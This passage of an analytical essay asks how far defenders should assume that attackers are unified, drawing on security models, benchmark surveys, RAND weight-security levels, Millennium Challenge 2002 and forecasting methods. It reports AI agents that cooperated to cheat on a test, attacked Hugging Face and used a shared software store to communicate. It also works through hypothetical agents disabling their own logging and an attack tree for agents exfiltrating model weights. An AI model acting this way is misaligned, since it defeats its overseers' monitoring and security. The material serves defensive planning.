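If this is right, the number of attackers will become a poorer guide to the number of attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says skilled labour has been the main limit on attack volume and expects frontier AI to remove that limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm from AI-enabled attacks, concedes that with fully autonomous agents, the volume may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber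 Offense* (2026) expects a smaller change between 2026 and 2028, in which most small criminals don't become advanced hackers but can buy services that adapt known attacks and guide the buyer through a break-in. In the model's terms, that would mean more groups with a 2% chance, and perhaps some with 4%.

Defenders can answer numbers with layers. In Lohn's simplest model, $N$ independent attackers each have to get past $n$ defences, and each defence fails with probability $p$. The chance of at least one breach is

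$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

With ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have about a 0.1% chance of a breach. Keeping that chance the same against a million attackers would take only about 25 such defences, because each added layer multiplies the attackers' difficulty.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so an attacker who has beaten a defence once can always get past it again. Suppose there are 15 defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. A hundred thousand attackers would then have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one breach between them, and doubling the number of defences would reduce that chance to far below one in a million.

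Both results assume that the defences fail independently. A hospital whose 15 defences all depend on the same administrator's password has fewer than 15 independent defences. The version with learning also assumes that attackers share little of what they find, for fear that defenders are listening. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries with hundreds of others within hours, so a defender who relied on this model and underestimated coordination could be badly surprised.

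### Where the effort goes

If AI developers and researchers overestimate how united their opponents are, we would expect their work to lean towards scheming, takeover and secret collusion, and away from accidents and unreliability. The available counts don't show this clearly.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted them by the risks that each mainly addresses, and a few benchmarks count under two:

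| Main risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Wrong goals and gaming of targets | 4 |
| Physical and wider surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

The strongest evidence of a skew is that none of the benchmarks is mainly about reliability. Seven touch on it, but none tests whether one agent's error can cascade through a group. Some of this gap may come from how tests are labeled, since Li and colleagues left out tests of ordinary performance, where researchers often study reliability.

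A scheming AI doesn't seem to be the main concern in the rest of the table, where only the six benchmarks on autonomy test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown. Seventeen test how agents respond to pressure from users or from hostile material in their surroundings. The nine on groups of agents include three about collusion, but all nine run in sandboxes and give agents only limited tools. Such a test would probably have missed what happened in July 2026, when agents used a shared software store as a message board.

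A different sample gives nearly the opposite result. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to match 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks to the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. None tested whether it could evade human oversight or copy itself. But 115,700 of the questions came from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. An anatomy question can show that a model invents answers, but it is meant to test knowledge of anatomy.

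Neither count covers the dangerous-capability tests that developers run on their own models before release. Those tests directly influence release decisions, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many involve a unified opponent.

Research papers seem to cover a fairly broad range of risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted how often risks came up in AI safety research. Inputs unlike the training data appeared 140 times, miscoordination between agents and conflicts between agents' goals 66 times each, resistance to shutdown 34 times, and AI-assisted coups and political destabilisation 20 times. Collusion in markets or through hidden messages appeared only 6 times. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, also found a wide range of risks and disputed the idea that the field is mainly about existential threats. *GT-HarmBench*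 (2026) argues that earlier work on groups of agents concentrates on conflict and misses miscoordination. The equal counts for conflict and miscoordination suggest that this is overstated for papers, though it may be truer of benchmarks.

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, had a different impression in an older post on planning for existential risk. It found that many discussions included only threats from AI agents themselves and left out accidents, misuse and competitive pressure. Writers on existential risk may well be more drawn to a single AI opponent than AI safety researchers in general, but the post doesn't give a count of such discussions.

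Evidence about people and money is thinner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which makes the case for insuring AI agents, guesses that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge among many agents. It adds that, of the major safety efforts it lists, none models failures that strike many agents at once. Experts seem to want such work. In an *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities, measuring and securing systems of many agents ranked seventh and eighth out of 105 areas. There seems to be no published count of how funders divide their grants among work on unified adversaries, scattered attackers and accidents.

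Incident records can't yet provide the comparison either. The public database of AI hacking incidents includes only attacks, so it can't show how often accidents happen. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures on how many large financial firms suffer AI-enabled attacks each year. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, cyberattacks involving AI already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, the study's threshold for an economic catastrophe. If so, many separate crimes have already added up to a catastrophe without one adversary coordinating them, but the comment is an opinion, not a measurement.

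### Accidents, wrong goals and rare catastrophes

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become more varied as they reason for longer. They therefore want more effort to go into preventing unpredictable accidents, and less exclusive attention to coherent malice. They also want alignment researchers to put relatively more weight on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and on goal misspecification, in which the developers reward the wrong thing.

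The second recommendation may seem odd, since a model that has learned the wrong goal makes consistent errors, and Hägele and colleagues stress inconsistent ones. Their reason is that consistent error has two sources:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. Suppose a hospital trains an AI to handle computer faults and rewards it for every request it closes. A more capable model will get better at closing requests, so its random errors and the first gap should both shrink. The second gap won't, because the hospital wanted the faults repaired, not just the requests closed. Hägele and colleagues worry that this gap will dominate in capable models, though they believe their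 own tasks had little of it.

In the July attack, hundreds of agents cooperated to cheat on a test. This supports the emphasis on reward hacking but doesn't fit a picture of isolated accidents. Training that made cheating less attractive would have removed the agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face, whether they acted alone or together.

The main objection to shifting effort towards accidents is that frequency is a poor basis for a budget. Hägele and colleagues measured the share of errors that are inconsistent, which is little evidence of the share of harm those errors cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI causes a hundred accidents a year at $5 million each, and that each year there is a one in a thousand chance of a coordinated attack that would cost $1 trillion. The attack is 100,000 times rarer, but its expected cost is $1 billion a year, twice that of the accidents.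 It could therefore be reasonable to spend most of the budget on preventing such an attack, even though one has never happened.

Even then, the next dollar should go where it prevents the most loss. If $10 million would either halve the accidents, saving $250 million a year, or cut the chance of the attack by a tenth, saving $100 million, the accidents should come first despite their smaller total cost. This comparison doesn't work for a permanent loss such as human extinction, because nobody can recover and do better next time. Convergence Analysis notes that a constant 1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe amounts to about a 63% chance over a century.

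The two kinds of harm also affect each other. Convergence Analysis points out that a smaller disaster might weaken a society's ability to deal with a larger one, or might serve as a warning that prompts people to prepare.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability of the rare attack. If the chance of the trillion-dollar attack is one in 100,000 a year instead of one in a thousand, its expected cost falls to $10 million, a fiftieth of the cost of the accidents. Planners cannot determine from the record of past attacks which estimate is closer.

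## When is it right to plan for a perfect opponent, and how can red teams play an imperfect one?

When nobody can say how likely a coordinated attack is, defenders can try to build something that would withstand one. Cryptographers have worked this way for more than a century. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. An army that follows this principle doesn't have to estimate how likely it is that a spy has stolen the cipher's design.

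In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao went further, with a model in which the attacker controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, alter and redirect every message, and can send messages in anyone's name, but can't decrypt a message without the right key. One of their examples works like this if two hospitals are exchanging a patient's record:

1. Hospital A encrypts the record so that only hospital B can read it, and attaches a label naming A as the sender.
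2. The attacker intercepts the message, replaces A's name on the label with another name, and sends it on to B.
3. B decrypts the record. To confirm receipt, B encrypts it again for whoever the label names and sends it back.
4. The reply goes to the attacker, who can read it.

The attacker gets the record without breaking the encryption. If A puts its name inside the encrypted part and B replies only to that name, changing the label no longer helps the attacker.

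Treating all attackers as one does no harm in this kind of analysis, because twenty attackers on a network can't do anything that one attacker in control of the whole network couldn't. As with the cipher designed for a constant eavesdropper, a defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops anyone who can do less. The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker wants, so it applies equally to a spy service, a bored teenager and a faulty program.

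### When the argument fails

The argument depends on having a defence that somebody can show to be safe, and nobody can yet show this for an AI model's behaviour. Rescorla notes that a model may misbehave on inputs very similar to its training data, even after behaving properly in tests. Best practice is therefore to assume that it will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. A hospital can't prove that its scheduling agent will never try to delete patient records, but it can give the agent an account without permission to delete them. This guarantee holds only if the hospital understands its own systems correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, but they all used the same software store.

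The defence also has to be practical. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI companies could protect the know-how behind their models, some of which a person could give away in a short conversation. Stopping the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. That would make a company harder to steal from but also less well coordinated. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons makers had a similar problem, since secrecy kept them from getting help.

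Planning for a strong opponent also covers a weaker one only if the weaker one does nothing the stronger one wouldn't. This is the condition planners most easily overlook. Dolev and Yao's model meets it because it allows the attacker every possible move, including stupid ones. But a planner who imagines a brilliant criminal usually considers only the moves that criminal would choose.

Suppose a hospital can protect either its backups or the pumps that deliver drugs to patients. An attack would cost the hospital $10 million if it hit unprotected backups and $50 million if it stopped unprotected pumps. A competent extortionist will attack the backups and leave the pumps alone, because stopping the pumps could kill someone and bring in far more police. A confused attacker, who can't tell the machines apart, is equally likely to hit either.

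| | Loss to the extortionist | Average loss to the confused attacker | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the backups | $0 | $25 million | $50 million |
| Protect the pumps | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The hospital should protect its backups if it is sure it faces the extortionist, but this leaves it with five times the average loss if the attacker is confused. The extortionist also isn't the worst case in the cryptographer's sense, because the extortionist has goals that rule out some kinds of damage. A hospital preparing for the worst case would use the last column and protect the pumps.

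### Grading the opponent

Most organisations can't afford to defend everything against everyone, so they choose a level of attacker to stop. The levels that AI companies refer to most come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) examined how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. After interviewing 32 experts, the researchers defined five categories of attack by the resources behind them:

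| Category | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One capable person | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person with existing tools | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
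| 5. Top-priority operations by the best state services | 1,000 specialists with state support | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The experts then estimated how feasible each attack method would be for each category. The researchers published rough averages and stress that the categories are thresholds on a continuum. Each of the five categories has a corresponding security level, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop most attacks from category 3 and below.

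The categories can account for disunity only indirectly. Conti had about 80 people, but an analyst who thought they got in one another's way could rate the gang as comparable to ten professionals who worked well together. Its rating on RAND's scale would then reflect its overall strength but not the reason for it. The scale also omits how many attackers are in each category and how likely they are to do damage by mistake. A company's own AI agents are hard to place on the scale because they start inside the network, like a single disloyal employee, but can number in the thousands.

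Developers have used the levels in different ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic described the attackers in words, saying that the security standard it adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published in 2026, turns RAND's top level into requirements for data centres that are intended to be compatible with productive work. In all of these, the security required depends on what a model can do and who might want to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the dependence on the attacker explicit by describing what it would take to stop a given attacker and leaving companies to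 decide which attackers to stop.

### Red teams have no factions

Organisations often test their defences with a red team, a group assigned to play the opponent. Suppose a hospital chain hires five testers to break into its network. It has hired a unitary adversary, because the testers share a contract, an aim and a room, and none of them will be arrested, go on holiday while holding the only password or sell patient records for personal profit. The hospital may also have given them a map of the network.

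The hospital needs this if it wants to know whether there is a way in. But it can't infer much from the testers' success about how often a real gang would succeed, because the gang might break up before it reached the backups. The testers also aren't stronger than every real opponent, since five people with two weeks can't try as many things as the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

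The best-known dispute over a red team followed Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise in which the opponent was supposed to be divided. It ran for three weeks in July and August 2002, involved about 13,500 people and cost $250 million. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced Red, a country on the Persian Gulf that had lost control of the general commanding its southern forces. The organisers wanted to assess new methods of war, including "effects-based operations", which combine force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure.

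Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played the rogue commander. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), was secret for more than twenty years. Red also included a head of government, played by a former ambassador, and terrorists, pirates and a fishing company, each with its own objectives. Van Riper hid his plans from the ambassador and suspected the ambassador was doing the same. After the exercise he read the ambassador's notes and found he had been right.

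On 27 July Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack and struck first. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat the simulated battle group in ten minutes. The exercise's control group, which acted as referee, ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that the group had reached this ruling by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

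Two days later the exercise director began giving orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. Staff ordered some of Red's air defences to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. The control group later made Red's troops surrender two islands, because Blue couldn't gather enough force to take all four. It also told Blue where to find the rogue commander, whose death it had scheduled for 9 August.

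Van Riper concluded that the organisers had "scripted" the exercise to give Blue a quick victory, and that they could present it only as training. General William Kernan, whose command had run it, disagreed at a September press conference, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), saying that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Real troops and aircraft took part, and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had used chemical weapons on a landing zone, a commander in a real war would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither.

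Kernan agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but said the fleet had been in the wrong place. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. The sinking is therefore weak evidence about how a real American fleet would have fared, although people often cite it as proof that low-tech attackers can beat such a fleet.

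The later, scripted fighting is equally weak evidence that Blue's methods worked. U.S. Joint Forces Command, Kernan's organisation, called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of those methods so far, but Kernan himself said only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. He and Van Riper disagreed more about whether the exercise was honest than about what it had shown. The two methods Kernan held back, effects-based operations and a system for analysing the enemy as a whole, were the same two that Van Riper said had shown no evident benefit.

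Red teams that want to play a divided opponent can learn more from what happened to Red's factions than from the sinking. The control group at first ordered Red to make clear that the southern general was a rogue, partly because Blue had too few people to handle an ambiguous relationship between him and his government. The exercise director reversed the order two days later. Terrorists carried out 13 successful attacks in the region and nine more in Blue's area of operations, but most had no effect because the referees never worked out the consequences. Simulating a divided enemy takes more staff than simulating a united one, and the exercise was short of staff.

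Red's disunity was also partly a disguise. Van Riper wanted Blue to see a fragmented enemy, and he listed ambiguity as one of Red's three strategies. His report describes the factions as an advantage to Red and doesn't mention any of them ruining another's plan, which real factions would have done sooner or later. The secrecy between Van Riper and the ambassador was closer to real disunity, because neither could be sure what the other would do.

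Blue and the control group also had trouble imagining how Red would operate. Staff assessing the effects of attacks on Red's communications assumed that its officers would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Red's officers were instead using couriers and flashing lights, and Van Riper had given them general aims so they could act without further orders. This was mirror-imaging (expecting an opponent to act as you would), and it took detailed briefings to correct.

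The American side in the exercise also acted as a confused attacker. Kernan described how a weapons specialist chose a munition to destroy a store of chemical or biological weapons without full information about what was inside. The strike destroyed the store but would have caused "horrific" civilian casualties. The decision never reached Blue's commander. An enemy analyst who learned of the deaths might well have assumed that the Americans intended them.

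### Thinking about factions, or playing them

Red Hat analysis is the simplest way to imagine an opponent's decisions. The analyst describes a situation as the opponent would see it, asks "What would I do in this position?", and writes down the choice and the reasons for it. To allow for divisions within a group, the analyst can repeat the exercise for each person who would have to help, noting what that person knows, wants and could refuse to do. In the invented hospital gang, those people are the boss, the member who holds the password and the two who would rather sell the records.

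Experiments suggest that imagining oneself in someone else's position does very little to help predict their decisions. In *Role Thinking*, 27 postgraduate students at a naval school and 103 less experienced students did this for the parties in nine real conflicts, then chose the likeliest decision from a list. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. But when groups of inexperienced students took the parties' roles and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Red Hat analysis is supposed to draw on people who know the opponent well, which might improve on these scores.

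A game with separately played factions uses the method that did better. It could run as follows:

1. The organisers write a separate brief for each faction, with its own aims, resources and secrets.
2. They put the players in different rooms and pass messages through an umpire, who delays or loses some of them.
3. Players may refuse orders, stall, lie to one another or change sides.
4. The umpire works out the consequences of every action, including accidents.
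5. Different players repeat the game several times. Then a single team plays all the factions, to see how much difference unity makes.

The third and fourth steps are the ones that Millennium Challenge mostly lacked.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined results from eight real conflicts, most of them business or labour disputes. Students who acted out the conflicts predicted the decision correctly 62% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, were right 31% of the time, as were students who used their unaided judgement. Before seeing any results, 77 people predicted how accurate the groups would be, and their median guesses were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-players.

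Eight conflicts is a small sample, and accuracy varied widely. Role-players were right 90% of the time about a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over the Euphrates, but only 29% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists. Nearly all the conflicts were also between separate parties. The one that most resembles a divided opponent involved managers within a single company competing for money and status. Role-players were right about it 59% of the time, compared with 35% for students using their judgement and 22% for game theorists. This is encouraging, but it comes from only 17 role-playing forecasts of one conflict.

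Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Such players are hard to find for a ransomware gang but easy to find for AI agents, because copies of the same model can play them. The organisers would have to keep the copies from realising it was a game, or at least check whether knowing this changed their behaviour.

### "No central plan" as a hypothesis

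Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on their first explanation. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and discards evidence that fits them all. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis that conflicts with the least evidence, checks whether that result depends on one or two doubtful items, and notes what future evidence would change it. An analyst who worries about overrating an opponent's unity can include "no central plan" as a hypothesis.

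Suppose an AI company finds that forty of its agents, all copies of one model, turned off logging of their own work in the same week. They may have conspired, but it's also possible that each copy discovered separately that logging slowed it down, or that they all followed a mistaken instruction in a setup file.

| Evidence | Shared plan | No central plan | Faulty setup file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty agents used the same command | Fits | Fits | Fits |
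| Agents on a separate network, with no contact, did it equally often | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| It happened only on jobs that were running late | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Some agents' notes mention advice from other agents | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Number of conflicts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The identical command probably alarmed the staff most, but they should ignore it because it doesn't help them choose between the hypotheses. The faulty-file hypothesis ranks last, and the other two tie because basic ACH counts conflicts without measuring how serious they are.

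The staff can break the tie with probabilities. Suppose they think there was a 10% chance of seeing the same behaviour on the separate network if the agents shared a plan, and an 80% chance if they didn't. For the notes, they put the chances at 90% and 30%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour "no central plan" by

$$\frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 2.7 \text{ to } 1.$$

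If the staff considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand and have ruled out the setup file, they should now put the chance of a shared plan at about 27%. That is high enough to justify checking how the agents communicate.

The table also wrongly treats the hypotheses as exclusive. Perhaps most of the agents found the trick alone and a few passed it on. OpenAI's agents invented some practices separately and copied others from the message board. The staff would need a fourth column for partial coordination, which might well be the best explanation.

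A US law passed in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September and the Iraq failure, required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, according to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. Tests of ACH since then have been disappointing. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had training in ACH. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. However, 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table without being told to, so the trial partly compared ACH with something close to it.

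In another trial, 191 law students assessed a criminal suspect. Those who used ACH reached much the same view of the suspect's guilt as those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both trials used evidence that was easier to interpret than most intelligence reports. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, and again ACH offered no advantage.

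Dhami and colleagues tested the table's layout on 161 university staff and students. A table with hypotheses in rows, which lets people read all the evidence about one hypothesis in a single line, reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Heuer's version, which puts hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, didn't reduce it. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so they may not have needed the help.

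None of these trials measured whether people overrated an opponent's unity. Adding "no central plan" to the list might help even if the rest of ACH doesn't, because it makes analysts consider an explanation they find unsatisfying. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving analysts the early evidence from cases that later leaks or archives have settled. Half of the analysts would receive a list of hypotheses that included "no central plan". Some of the cases would have to involve a real plan, because otherwise analysts could score well just by being sceptical.

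### Attack trees that include failure

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the steps that could achieve it. Some steps are alternatives, and others are all necessary. If the steps are independent, their probabilities combine as they did for the hospital gang's plan.

Suppose the same company worries that its agents might smuggle out a copy of their model. They would first need access to it, through either a stolen key, with a 30% chance of success, or a flaw in a server, with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. Ten agents must then each send a tenth of the model to a computer outside the company. Each has a 95% chance of doing this correctly, so the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Finally, there is a 50% chance that nobody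 notices in time. The whole plan works with probability

$$0.44 \times 0.60 \times 0.5 \approx 0.13.$$

The company's experts would have to guess most of these numbers, much as RAND's experts did, and no one seems to have tested whether attack trees make forecasts more accurate. The agents' failures might also share a cause, as in the model of plans whose parts fail together. But writing down the failure rates at least lets colleagues argue about each one separately.

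Most attack trees stop at a failed step. To represent an imperfect opponent, the company should also consider what each failure leaves behind. The chance that the agents get access but at least one bungles its part of the transfer is about $0.44 \times 0.40 \approx 0.18$. This is more likely than a successful theft, and it could leave pieces of the model and perhaps a working key on an outside computer, where a stranger might find them. No planner would aim for that outcome, so a red team told to steal the model would be unlikely to test for it.
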